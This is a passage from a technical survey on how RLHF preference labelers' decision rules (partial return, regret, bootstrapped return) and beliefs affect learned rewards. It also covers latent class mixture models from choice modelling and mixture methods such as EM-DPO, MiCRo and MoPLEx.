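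Each segment was a random walk of length 3 from a random square, and the simulated labelers chose by bootstrapped return with logistic noise. Marklund and Van Roy removed pairs that ended in the same square, which made the problem harder. They then fitted $r$ and $V$ to each labeler's choices separately, with one free parameter for each reward and each value. They recovered the shared reward function from either set of choices. They needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the learned rewards run from 0 to 1. That is about eight times as many labels as in the whole delivery dataset, for a task with 25 squares. The simulated labelers were built to follow the rule, so the result shows that the fitting works but gives no evidence about people.

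Learning slowed when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the value function by 2, 4 or 8. Large differences in $V$ make a choice nearly certain whatever the rewards are. If two segments have equal final values, an extra reward of 1 for one of them raises the probability that it is chosen from 0.50 to 0.73. If that segment's final value is already higher by 4, the same extra reward raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993, which is hard to detect. Comparing only segments with the same end state removes this problem, and sped up learning most where the value function was largest.

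### One value function for both labelers

If the labels were anonymous, an engineer couldn't fit the two labelers separately. The simulation doesn't cover this case, but we can work out what would happen from its numbers. The labeler who expects solid walls thinks the goal is 8 moves from the bottom left corner, and the one who expects wrapping thinks it is 2. Both think it is 4 moves from the centre. Each move takes 1/0.9 steps on average, and each step before reaching the goal means missing a reward of 1. The corner is therefore worth 4.4 less than the centre to the first labeler and 2.2 more to the second.

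Suppose one segment ends in that corner and the other in the centre. Neither is long enough to reach the goal, so their rewards are equal. The first labeler chooses the corner segment with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.90. If each provides half the labels, the average probability is 0.46. A single value function fitted to that average gives the two squares almost equal values, although neither labeler values them that way.

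A wrong $V$ would matter little if $r$ were still right, but pooling can distort $r$ too. Suppose two labelers of a household robot agree that washing dishes is worth 1 and standing idle is worth 0. One thinks a robot in the kitchen will go on to do 3 points more useful work than one in the living room, and the other thinks the opposite. They compare a segment where the robot washes dishes and ends in the kitchen with one where it idles and ends in the living room. The first labeler chooses washing with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.12, for an average of 0.55. Swapping the rooms gives the same average. In a logistic model, 0.55 corresponds to a difference of 0.2 in value, so washing dishes appears to be worth only 0.2.

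If the dataset compares dusting with idling only in segments that end in the same room, the engineer correctly estimates that dusting is worth 0.5. The pooled model then ranks dusting above washing dishes, although both labelers prefer washing dishes. More labels of the same kinds wouldn't correct the mistake, because the model fits all these averages perfectly.

There are two ways to avoid this. If the dataset records who gave each label, an engineer can fit one shared $r$ and a separate $V$ for each labeler, though 40 labels from one person reveal little about her beliefs. Otherwise, the engineer can use pairs with the same end state. The final values then cancel whatever each labeler believes, so the engineer can infer the shared rewards from the pooled labels. Such pairs are easy to arrange on a small grid, but two clips of a real robot rarely end in the same state.

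### Beliefs about what the system can do

Labelers may also disagree about how well the system will act. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for one that may swerve. Their choice model scores a segment by

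$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-V^{\pi}(s_t)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the labeler imagines the system will follow, and $Q^{\pi}$ and $V^{\pi}$ are the expected future rewards under it. If she imagines perfect behaviour, this is regret with its sign reversed. Bootstrapped return can also take in such beliefs, since a labeler with a low opinion of the driver will put a low $V$ on a state near the cliff.

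To see whether these beliefs affect real choices, Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups in an experiment with driving simulator videos. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

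Of the 259 people recruited, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly dropped 8 of these to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either.

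Random assignment makes it likely that the videos caused the difference, but watching a crash might also make people care more about safety, which would be a change in values. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4, a language model, used the answers to rate the safety of the car's driving, and its ratings were lower for the group that saw the crash. This suggests that beliefs about the car changed too. The experiment can't show whether people used the new beliefs to judge decisions or to forecast outcomes, and it doesn't measure how much labelers' beliefs vary without a video.

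Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the consequences on a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs, using four rates at which the agent moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, labels from someone who expected perfect control led to an average return of 7.9, and labels from someone who expected random moves half the time led to 3.5. When the agent did move at random half the time, the returns were −8.5 and −7.4, so the second labeler's labels were better. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates. The exception was 10%, where labels that assumed perfect control led to a higher return (3.1) than labels that assumed the true rate (1.5).

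A labeler can also be wrong about what happened in the segment itself. In one well-known case, people watching a simulated robot hand thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. The forecast $V$ doesn't cover such mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the feedback as a judgment of the behaviour the labeler believed she saw. They show when this reveals her values, given a known model of her beliefs.

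### When the engineer assumes the wrong rule

An engineer might do best to assume that labelers judge by bootstrapped return, even if some use a simpler rule. Marklund and Van Roy compare each rule labelers might use with each rule an engineer might assume. The table shows whether the learned reward function matches the labelers' goals, given unlimited data. The entries for labelers who judge by regret apply only if the engineer knows how the environment really works.

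| Rule labelers use | Engineer assumes partial return | Engineer assumes regret | Engineer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

An engineer who assumes bootstrapped return succeeds wherever either of the other assumptions would, but has to estimate a value for every state as well as the rewards, which takes more labels.

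A task with two states, good and bad, shows how assuming regret can fail when labelers judge by partial return. In each state the system can stay or move to the other. Staying in the good state has a reward of −0.1, and moving out of it has a reward of 0. In the bad state, both actions have a reward of −1. The best policy is to stay in the good state and lose 0.1 per step. But a labeler who compares single steps by partial return slightly prefers moving out, with a probability of 0.52, because she ignores where the move leads. An engineer who assumes regret concludes that moving out is the better decision. The system then always leaves the good state, and it loses 0.5 per step on average even if it returns at once each time. An engineer who assumes bootstrapped return would find that $V$ is 0 everywhere, recover the true rewards and keep the system in the good state.

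The common assumption of partial return fails when labelers judge by bootstrapped return. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines single-step segments that begin in the same state, where rewards depend only on the state. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so labelers choose by the value of the next state. An engineer who assumes partial return treats that value as a reward. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward function equals the labeler's value function plus a constant.

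Their example has a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 and a goal with a reward of 20. From the waiting state, an attempt to reach the stepping stone succeeds one time in 15. From the stepping stone, the system can stay or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states, which earns an average reward of 1.1 per step. If labelers know the optimal values, the learned reward for the stepping stone is about 16.8 points above that for the waiting state, because the goal is only one step away, and the learned reward for the goal is 18.9 points above it. A system trained on these learned rewards stays on the stepping stone forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

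Marklund and colleagues see a similar failure in an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

### Labelers who reward good decisions

The table has a "yes" for labelers who judge by regret with correct beliefs, even though they don't judge by bootstrapped return. In pair B from the first section, a labeler who judges by regret usually chooses the lost gamble over the safe option. A labeler who judges by bootstrapped return would usually choose the safe option whatever her beliefs, because both options end the task and leave nothing to forecast.

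The model can still fit her labels if the engineer lets the rewards mean something different. Marklund and Van Roy set $V$ to 0 and replace each reward with the action's advantage, or negative regret. In pair B, the gamble then has a reward of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe option has −1.1. These numbers reproduce her choices exactly, and a system trained on them correctly gambles. In a 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues had already proved that exact advantages lead to the same optimal policies as the true rewards. They also found that small errors can do harm if they shift the learned advantage of the best action in some state away from 0. The system may then find a loop whose rewards add up to more than 0 and repeat it forever.

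Unlike the labeler's true rewards, advantages also depend on the odds. If the chance of winning fell from 0.1 to 0.04, the gamble would lose 0.16 on average. A system with the true rewards, 20 for a win and −1 for a loss, would switch to the safe option once it was given the new odds. A system trained on the advantages would keep gambling. It would also gamble if the chance had been 0.04 all along and the labeler had wrongly believed it was 0.1, because her belief would be built into the learned rewards. Bootstrapped return was meant to prevent this confusion of goals and beliefs.

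If some labelers in a dataset judge pair B by outcomes and others judge it by decisions, no single reward function fits both groups. This is true even if each labeler has her own value function, as long as the value after the end of the task is 0.

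## Several decision rules in one dataset: latent class models

A model can fit both groups if it contains both rules and estimates how many labelers follow each. Researchers who study consumer and travel choices already build such models. In a latent class model, each person belongs to one of several classes, each with its own choice model. The classes are latent because the data don't show who belongs to which. In most of these models, the classes share a decision rule and differ only in tastes, such as how much people care about price. *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models* (Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly, 2011) instead gave each class a different rule and fitted the model to surveys of travellers.

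### The case for more than one rule

Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, compare most tests of decision theories to a horse race. Researchers fit each theory to everyone's choices, pick the one that fits best and discard the others, even when the difference in fit is small. If some people follow one theory and some follow another, the result depends on who took part and the choices they were given. Harrison and Rutström think this is an important reason why different experiments have favored different theories. Hess and colleagues make a similar argument about travel surveys. Different rules fit best in different datasets, so people within one dataset may also follow different rules.

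The delivery experiment also compared regret with partial return on the pooled answers of 50 people. An alternative is to test the rules on each person separately. The economists John Hey and Chris Orme did this in 1994 with choices between lotteries, but they collected 200 choices from each of 80 subjects, compared with about 36 per subject in the delivery experiment.

A latent class model can work with fewer answers per person because it uses everyone's answers to estimate the choice models and class sizes. It uses one person's answers only to estimate which class she probably belongs to.

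### The likelihood of one labeler's answers

Suppose that labeler $n$ makes $T_n$ comparisons and gives the answer $y_{nt}$ to comparison $t$. There are $M$ possible rules, and a share $\pi_m$ of labelers follows rule $m$. The probability of her whole sequence of answers is

$$P_n=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\prod_{t=1}^{T_n}P_m(y_{nt}\mid r).$$

The logistic formula with rule $m$'s score gives $P_m(y_{nt}\mid r)$, the probability of one answer under that rule. The product is the probability of all her answers if she follows rule $m$. The engineer doesn't know which rule she follows, so the formula sums these products over the rules, weighting each by the share of labelers who follow that rule.

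The engineer fits the model by finding the shares and the reward function that maximise the log-likelihood, $\sum_n \ln P_n$. Hess and colleagues usually give each class its own parameters, but in the formula above all classes have the same reward function $r$, so labelers differ only in their rule.

The product runs over a person's whole sequence of comparisons because the model assumes that she uses one rule throughout. If the sum over rules were inside the product, she could switch rules before every comparison. The two versions predict different patterns of choices across the sequence even when their average choice probabilities are the same.

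Suppose half the judgments in a dataset are based on partial return and half on regret, and each labeler compares five pairs like pair B, where a good gamble happened to lose and the alternative was a safe option. Labelers are expected to choose the lost gamble 51% of the time, whether each keeps one rule or picks one at random for each comparison. If they keep their rules, 12% of them will choose the gamble all five times, because almost a quarter of the regret group will do so. If they switch at random, only 3% will. An engineer can tell these cases apart this way only if the dataset records who gave each label.

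### Classifying a labeler

Once the engineer has estimates of the shares and the reward function, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular labeler follows each rule. Suppose 20% of labelers judge by regret and the other 80% by partial return. One labeler chooses the lost gamble in four of five comparisons like pair B. The chance of each such choice is 0.750 under regret and 0.269 under partial return, so the probability that she judges by regret is

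$$\frac{0.2\times 0.750^4\times 0.250}{0.2\times 0.750^4\times 0.250+0.8\times 0.269^4\times 0.731}\approx 0.84.$$

Before she answered, the odds were four to one against regret. Each choice of the lost gamble multiplies the odds in favour of regret by 2.8, and each choice of the safe option divides them by 2.9. After all five answers, the odds are about five to one in favour. The probability of regret would be 0.39 if she had chosen the lost gamble three times, and 0.98 if she had chosen it every time.

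The engineer can't tell from these five answers whether a labeler judges by partial return or by the change in expected return, because both rules lead to the same choices in pair B. Telling them apart also requires comparisons like pair A, where only a labeler who judges by partial return is indifferent.

### Estimation with three classes

The engineer initially knows neither the shares nor the reward function. She could estimate the rewards by ordinary maximum likelihood if she knew each labeler's rule, and she could classify the labelers as above if she knew the rewards. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for mixture models, alternates between these two tasks. EM works as follows when the possible rules are partial return, the change in expected return, and regret, and all labelers share one reward function.

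1. Start with a share of one third for each rule and a first guess at $r$, such as the reward function from a pooled model.
2. Compute the score of every segment under each rule. For every rule except partial return, this means solving the task for the current $r$.
3. For each labeler, compute the probability that she follows each rule, given her answers:
$$w_{nm}=\frac{\pi_m\prod_t P_m(y_{nt}\mid r)}{\sum_k \pi_k\prod_t P_k(y_{nt}\mid r)}.$$
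4. Replace each share $\pi_m$ with the average of $w_{nm}$ over all labelers.
5. Replace $r$ with the reward function that maximises
$$\sum_n\sum_m w_{nm}\sum_t \ln P_m(y_{nt}\mid r).$$
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the log-likelihood no longer rises.

Steps 2 and 3 are the expectation part, and steps 4 and 5 are the maximisation part. In step 5, every label counts three times, once under each rule, weighted by the probability that its labeler follows that rule.

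In a small example of how the shares change, ten labelers each compare five pairs like A and five like B. The engineer already has the right rewards, so she can skip step 5. The last three columns show the probability of each rule after the first pass through step 3.

| Number of labelers | Times they chose "towards goal" | Times they chose lost gamble | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
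|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Averaging over the ten labelers gives new shares of 0.60 for partial return, 0.29 for the change in expected return and 0.11 for regret. In the second round, the tenth labeler's probability of judging by regret falls from 0.95 to 0.88, because the estimated share for regret is now lower than the initial guess of one third. The shares then become 0.62, 0.29 and 0.09.

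If the rewards are unknown, the same choice can imply different things about them depending on who made it. The tenth labeler's choice of the lost gamble is mainly evidence that gambling is the better decision, while the same choice by one of the first six suggests that the loss is small.

Step 5 is the slow part, as it is when fitting regret alone. The engineer could speed it up with a library of ready-made policies, as Knox and colleagues did. With exact calculations, a round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so it is usually run from several starting points.

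Hess and colleagues had the same problem, although they estimated the shares and the class models together instead of alternating between them. They fitted each model from several random sets of starting values and kept the best result. The solutions were fairly stable.

### Drivers who look at one attribute

Hess and colleagues first tried their approach on a Danish survey in which 1,676 drivers each chose eight times between two car trips to work. The trips differed only in time and cost. About 14% of the drivers always chose the cheaper trip, and 6% always chose the faster one. These drivers may have considered only one attribute.

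The researchers fitted a model with three classes. Drivers in the first weigh time against cost, drivers in the second always take the cheaper trip, and drivers in the third always take the faster one. A driver can belong to either of the last two classes only if all eight of her choices follow that class's rule.

The researchers also fitted models in which every driver has her own weights for time and cost, drawn from a long-tailed distribution so that a few drivers can put very large weights on one or the other. The table compares the four models. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit, and random guessing would score −9,294. The third column is a geometric mean, as in the table for the delivery experiment.

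| Model | Log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual choice | Share in single-attribute classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, same tastes | −8,926 | 0.51 | – |
| Single-attribute classes added | −8,030 | 0.55 | 19% |
| One rule, varying tastes | −7,361 | 0.58 | – |
| Varying tastes and single-attribute classes | −7,350 | 0.58 | 10% |

Adding the single-attribute classes improves the fit a lot when the model gives all drivers who weigh time against cost the same tastes. Letting those tastes vary, without adding the classes, improves the fit even more. Adding the classes to the model with varying tastes gains only 10 points, which is still statistically significant, and the classes' combined share falls from 19% to just under 10%.

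About half of the apparent single-attribute drivers could therefore be people who weigh both attributes but care very strongly about one. Hess and colleagues doubt that an analyst could ever be sure that someone who always picks the cheapest option ignores travel time, because the survey may never have offered her a large enough time saving. But the remaining 10% affect the estimated tastes. Including the single-attribute classes in the model reduces the standard deviation of the value that drivers place on an hour of travel time from 268 to 126 Danish kroner.

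The estimated share also depends on how researchers define a rule. In another case study by Hess and colleagues, 996 British rail travellers each chose eight times between three tickets. The researchers combined ordinary trade-offs with elimination by aspects, a rule in which a person picks an attribute, discards the options that fail on it and repeats this with other attributes until one option is left. They tried four definitions of failing on time or fare. With one definition, an estimated 29% of travellers were in the elimination class, compared with between 7% and 9% with the other three. When the researchers let tastes vary among the travellers who made trade-offs, the 29% estimate fell to 12%, and the other three models no longer showed a separate elimination class.

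Assumptions about who belongs to a class can matter as much. *Modeling non-trading behavior* (Kazagli and de Lapparent, 2020) studied 1,522 people in Switzerland who each chose eight times between ways to travel, such as driving or taking public transport. About 55% always chose the one they had used on a recent trip, which the paper modelled as a rule of sticking with the usual choice. When everyone had the same probability of following this rule, the estimated share who followed it was 25%. When the probability depended on characteristics such as income, age and having a driving licence, the average probability was 49%. These results are preliminary, but both models used the same people and choices.

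### Regret about the option not taken

Hess and colleagues also combined utility with regret, but transport researchers use "regret" in a different sense from Knox and colleagues. In transport models, a traveller feels regret when an option she didn't take is better in some respect. Chorus (2010), in *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization*, defines the regret of option $i$ as

$$R_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta_m(x_{jm}-x_{im})}\big),$$

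where $x_{im}$ is the value of attribute $m$, such as the fare, and $\beta_m$ is its weight. If another option is much better on an attribute, the regret for that attribute is close to the weighted difference. If the other option is much worse, the regret is close to zero. A big advantage on one attribute therefore doesn't fully make up for a big disadvantage on another. Hess and colleagues used an earlier version that replaces the logarithm with $\max\{0,\beta_m(x_{jm}-x_{im})\}$ and counts only the competing option that causes the most regret.

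Knox and colleagues define regret by comparing each action with the best one available at that moment, whether or not either clip shows it. If both clips show the same bad driving, both have high regret under this definition. In the earlier transport version, both have zero regret, because neither clip is better than the other in any respect.

The regret rule favours compromises. Chorus gives an example with two equally important attributes, where the first option scores 1 and 2, the second scores 2 and 1, and the third scores 1.5 on both. All three have the same total, so a rule that adds up the scores gives each a 33% chance of being chosen. Under the regret rule, the third option's chance is 37%, because neither of the others beats it by much on either attribute.

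With only two options, this difference disappears. Let $V_i=\sum_m\beta_m x_{im}$ be the ordinary utility of option $i$, and let $d_m=\beta_m(x_{im}-x_{jm})$. Then

$$R_j-R_i=\sum_m\big[\ln(1+e^{d_m})-\ln(1+e^{-d_m})\big]=\sum_m d_m=V_i-V_j.$$

A traveller who minimises regret therefore has the same choice probabilities as one who maximises utility. The earlier version reduces in the same way, since $\max\{0,d_m\}-\max\{0,-d_m\}=d_m$. Each comparison in a standard preference dataset has only two items, so the data can't separate a class that follows the transport version of regret from one that follows ordinary utility. If the attributes are the rewards inside each clip, both classes judge by partial return. This equivalence doesn't apply to regret as Knox and colleagues define it.

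Hess and colleagues could separate utility from regret because their survey offered three options at a time. It covered 368 British rail and bus commuters, who each chose ten times between their current trip and two alternatives. The options differed in features such as travel time, fare, delays and how often the commuter had to stand.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Share in regret class |
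|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 7 | −3,402 | – |
| Regret only | 7 | −3,477 | 100% |
| Both, with the same weights | 10 | −3,288 | 20% |
| Both, with separate weights | 15 | −3,176 | 39% |
| Utility only, varying tastes | 11 | −3,239 | – |
| Both, with varying tastes in the utility class | 19 | −3,058 | 32% |

Varying tastes explain less here than in the Danish survey. The model with two rules and fixed tastes fits better than the model with utility alone and varying tastes. Adding a regret class to the utility model improves its fit by 181 points.

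However, the regret class, with its 39% share, may not consist of people who minimise regret. Its weight on fare is more than four times that of the utility class, and its weight on how often delays happen is zero. Hess and colleagues suspect that it includes people who simply hate high fares. When the model lets tastes vary within the utility class, the weights in the regret class are much more balanced.

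Another part of the improvement could arise because the class models link a person's ten choices, while the simplest models treat them as unrelated. To check this, the researchers added a random term for each person in a different analysis of the same survey. This improved the fit further but barely changed the mix of rules.

Hess and Stathopoulos (2013), in *A mixed random utility*, looked for evidence of the regret class outside the survey choices. Using the same commuters, they let the probability of belonging to the regret class depend on an unobserved character trait, which they estimated partly from how satisfied people were with their real journeys to work. Commuters whose choices fitted regret better tended to be more satisfied. They explain this by proposing that people who dislike regret have gradually arranged their commutes to avoid it. The link suggests that the classes capture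 a real difference between people, though not necessarily a difference in decision rule. Hess and Stathopoulos acknowledge that such models can show which rule better explains a person's choices, but not which rule the person used.

### Two theories of risky choice

Harrison and Rutström applied the same idea to choices under risk. They asked 158 students at the University of Central Florida to choose one lottery from each of 60 pairs, and paid them for three randomly selected choices. For some students, every prize was a gain of up to $15. Others received money first and then faced possible losses, or a mix of gains and losses. The researchers analysed 9,311 choices after leaving out the few in which a student was indifferent.

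One theory in the mixture was expected utility, in which people consider how much money they could end up with and weight the utility of each amount by its probability. The other was prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a starting point, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and distort probabilities.

Harrison and Rutström maximised

$$\sum_i \ln\big[\pi\,\ell_i^{EU}+(1-\pi)\,\ell_i^{PT}\big],$$

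where $\ell_i^{EU}$ and $\ell_i^{PT}$ are the probabilities of choice $i$ under the two theories. The estimated share $\pi$ of expected utility was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.69, and the share of prospect theory was 0.45. When the researchers let the shares depend on personal characteristics, men were much more likely than women to fit expected utility.

The sum in this formula runs over single choices rather than people, so the model allows the same person to follow one theory in some choices and the other elsewhere. Harrison and Rutström wanted to allow this because earlier experiments had found that support for expected utility depends on the lotteries on offer. The 0.55 is therefore a share of choices, and it doesn't mean that 87 of the 158 students used expected utility. Labelers might also judge by outcomes in one kind of clip and by decisions in another, which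 a model that assigns each labeler a single rule would miss.

The mixture also changed the estimates for prospect theory. When Harrison and Rutström assumed that prospect theory explained every choice, a loss counted about 1.4 times as much as an equal gain, and the estimated distortion of probabilities wasn't statistically significant. When they assumed it explained only some of the choices, the ratio rose to 5.8, with a standard error of 1.6, and the distortion became clear. If the mixture is right, the first estimates averaged over two kinds of choice and described neither well.

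The evidence for the mixture as a whole is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Harrison and Rutström compared the mixture with prospect theory alone using the Vuong test, which compares how probable the observed choices are under two models. The result favoured the mixture but was far from significant (the test statistic was 0.56, and the usual threshold is about 2).

### The best fit and the largest class

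A rule that fits better than its rivals when applied to everyone can still account for fewer people or choices than a rival does in a mixture. In the lottery experiment, the Vuong test overwhelmingly favours prospect theory over expected utility as a single theory for everyone, but the mixture gives expected utility a slightly larger share.

In another analysis of the British commuter survey, Hess and colleagues tested whether commuters judge times and fares as gains or losses relative to a reference point, which could be their current trip, a trip they would find acceptable or their ideal trip. When each model used one rule for everyone, the ideal trip fitted best, followed by the acceptable trip, the current trip and no reference point. When a single model included all four as classes, the order reversed, with the largest share in the class with no reference point and the smallest in the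 ideal-trip class.

| Reference point | Log-likelihood as the only rule | Share as one of four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal trip | −3,342 | 14% |
| Acceptable trip | −3,349 | 20% |
| Current trip | −3,366 | 24% |
| None | −3,369 | 41% |

The order of the three smaller classes is uncertain, but the rule that fits worst on its own clearly has the largest share. The mixture's log-likelihood is −3,073, far better than any single rule's.

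Flexibility is a likely reason for both reversals. Prospect theory has more parameters than expected utility, and it can make similar predictions when loss aversion and distortion are low. Both were roughly that low when prospect theory was fitted to every choice. Hess and colleagues suspect that the ideal trip fit best as a single rule because its extreme values gave the model more freedom.

Flexibility can't explain why regret beat partial return in the delivery experiment, since each had a single scaling factor.

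### Fitting the three rules to preference data

No study seems to have fitted partial return, regret and an expected-outcome rule as latent classes to a preference dataset. The closest is the blended model of Knox and colleagues, but it applies the same weights to all 50 subjects, so it describes a single combined rule rather than groups that use different rules.

Their paper does contain the formulas such a study would need. They note that their simpler formula for regret in deterministic tasks also seems to suit people who judge risky behaviour by its observed outcome. An engineer could therefore use the simpler formula for labelers who judge outcomes and the full one for those who judge decisions.

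The delivery game involves no chance, so even with a code for each subject, its data could support only two classes, one for partial return and one for the other two rules combined. Fitting all three rules would require a task that involves chance, and each labeler would have to compare several pairs like A and several like B.

It would probably also require many labelers. Harrison and Rutström warn that the likelihood becomes flatter as researchers add more rules that each explain some of the data, so quite different shares fit almost equally well. They recommend larger samples and combining data from comparable experiments.

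## Different values rather than different rules

A mixture of rules can fit choices better than a single rule even if nobody uses the second rule. In many of the mixtures above, each class had its own weights as well as its own rule, so the model could also separate travellers who cared a lot about fares from those who cared little. Labelers who seem to use different rules may likewise all use the same rule but have different values. Much of the research on disagreement among chatbot labelers starts from this assumption.

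### One rule, several reward functions

In the three-class example of the previous section, each class had its own rule and all classes shared a reward function. A mixture of reward functions does the opposite. It has one choice model, usually the logistic one, and $K$ reward functions. If a share $\pi_k$ of labelers has reward function $r_k$, the probability of labeler $n$'s answers is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{t=1}^{T_n}P(y_{nt}\mid r_k).$$

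Suppose all the labelers in the earlier example of a robot carrying a tray judge by partial return. Half of them value the spill in the fast clip at −3 and the delay in the slow clip at −1, and the other half value the spill at −1 and the delay at −3. The first group chooses the slow clip with probability 0.88, and the second chooses it with probability 0.12. Two reward functions, one for each group, reproduce both probabilities, while a pooled model predicts 0.50 for everyone.

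Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, fit a mixture of this kind to language models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that needs no separate reward function. DPO takes the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ to be

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Engineers put this reward into the logistic formula and adjust the model until the labels are as probable as possible.

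The mixture version, EM-DPO, uses expectation-maximisation to train one copy of the language model for each group. It estimates a labeler's group from all her comparisons, so the dataset must record who gave each label. Chidambaram and colleagues also assume that the prompts people see don't depend on their group. This assumption could fail if labelers write their own prompts.

In one test of EM-DPO, 1,500 simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 opinion-poll questions, with answer probabilities taken from real polls in their country. A single DPO model predicted 73.0% of choices on average across the four countries. EM-DPO's best model for each country predicted 73.5%, and models trained with the countries known predicted 74.0%. EM-DPO also raised the average gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers by 29% to 39%, but a larger gap means only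 that the model is more confident.

In another test, each simulated person had one of three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice. When people chose between two options, EM-DPO correctly predicted 52% and 55% of the two opposed personalities' choices. When they chose among three, it predicted 58% for both. Models trained with the personalities known predicted 76% and 77%.

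*MiCRo*, by contrast, needs no record of labelers. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that each comparison comes from one of $K$ groups and that the mix of groups depends on the prompt:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2))}}.$$

The weights $w_k(x)$ might favour a reward function for factual accuracy when the prompt is a medical question, and one for humour when the prompt asks for a joke. A small neural network learns the weights along with the reward functions, and a penalty discourages it from relying on only one of them. The researchers then retrain this network on a few examples that state what the user wants.

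In Shen and colleagues' tests, the groups were qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, verbosity and humour. They took two datasets that rate answers on 14 such qualities in total, turned the ratings into pairwise choices and mixed them together. With 50 examples per quality for the further stage, *MiCRo* predicted 82% of choices on one dataset and 78% on the other, compared with 66% and 76% for a single reward function. The best reward function for each quality predicted 92% and 81%, but someone would already have to know which one to use.

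Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, use longer rankings because pairs often contain too little information to separate several groups. Their choice model, the Plackett-Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of logistic choices. A labeler picks the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, she ranks them in that order with probability

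$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0}=0.67\times 0.73=0.49.$$

The method assigns each ranking to a group without using the labeler's identity. When the rankings are short, a language model writes extra answers and the algorithm places them below the existing ones. This placement is an approximation, and when Li and colleagues checked it, 81% of the extra answers scored lower.

One test had four groups, each ranking four answers by a different criterion. *MoPLEx* identified the right criterion for 71% of rankings, compared with about 27% for EM-DPO and *MiCRo*, which is barely better than guessing. But the test classified each ranking separately, so EM-DPO couldn't benefit from combining rankings from the same labeler. *MoPLEx* also correctly predicted 75% of the pairwise orders within rankings. This fell to 71% without the extra answers and to 66% with one group instead of four.

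| Method | What it assigns to a group | Needs a record of labelers | Groups in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | A labeler | Yes | Simulated people from four countries, three artificial personalities |
| *MiCRo* | A comparison, depending on the prompt | No | 14 qualities of an answer |
| *MoPLEx* | A ranking | No | Four criteria, 12 demographic profiles |

These tests show that algorithms can separate reward functions when researchers have built the differences into the data. They provide little evidence about how much real labelers' values differ, and none of the three papers compares its mixture with a mixture of rules. That comparison matters for unfinished behaviour, such as short clips of a robot, but would matter little for complete answers to a single prompt, where the rules agree. Travel researchers have made a similar comparison with their own rules.

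### How tastes can imitate a second rule

Hancock and Hess (2021), in *What is really uncovered by mixing different model structures*, explain how the confusion arises. Suppose every commuter maximises utility, but half give each pound of fare a weight of 1 and half a weight of 3. A researcher fits a model with one utility class and one regret class, using regret in its transport sense. The model can give the fare two different weights only by placing some commuters in the regret class. Maximum likelihood will do this whenever a second fare weight improves the fit more than using the wrong rule for those commuters worsens it.

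The researcher could report that half the commuters minimise regret when none of them do. If each choice has only two options, this does no harm, because regret and utility then give identical probabilities. With three or more options the rules differ, but often only slightly, and a large difference in tastes can easily outweigh this.

Researchers could avoid this by giving each rule several classes with different tastes, but such models have many parameters and are hard to estimate. Hancock and Hess propose a cheaper check, which they call model averaging. They first fit each rule separately to everyone's choices. They then keep all the fitted weights fixed and estimate only the share of each rule, by maximising

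$$\sum_n\ln\Big[\sum_m\pi_m L_n(\hat\theta_m)\Big].$$

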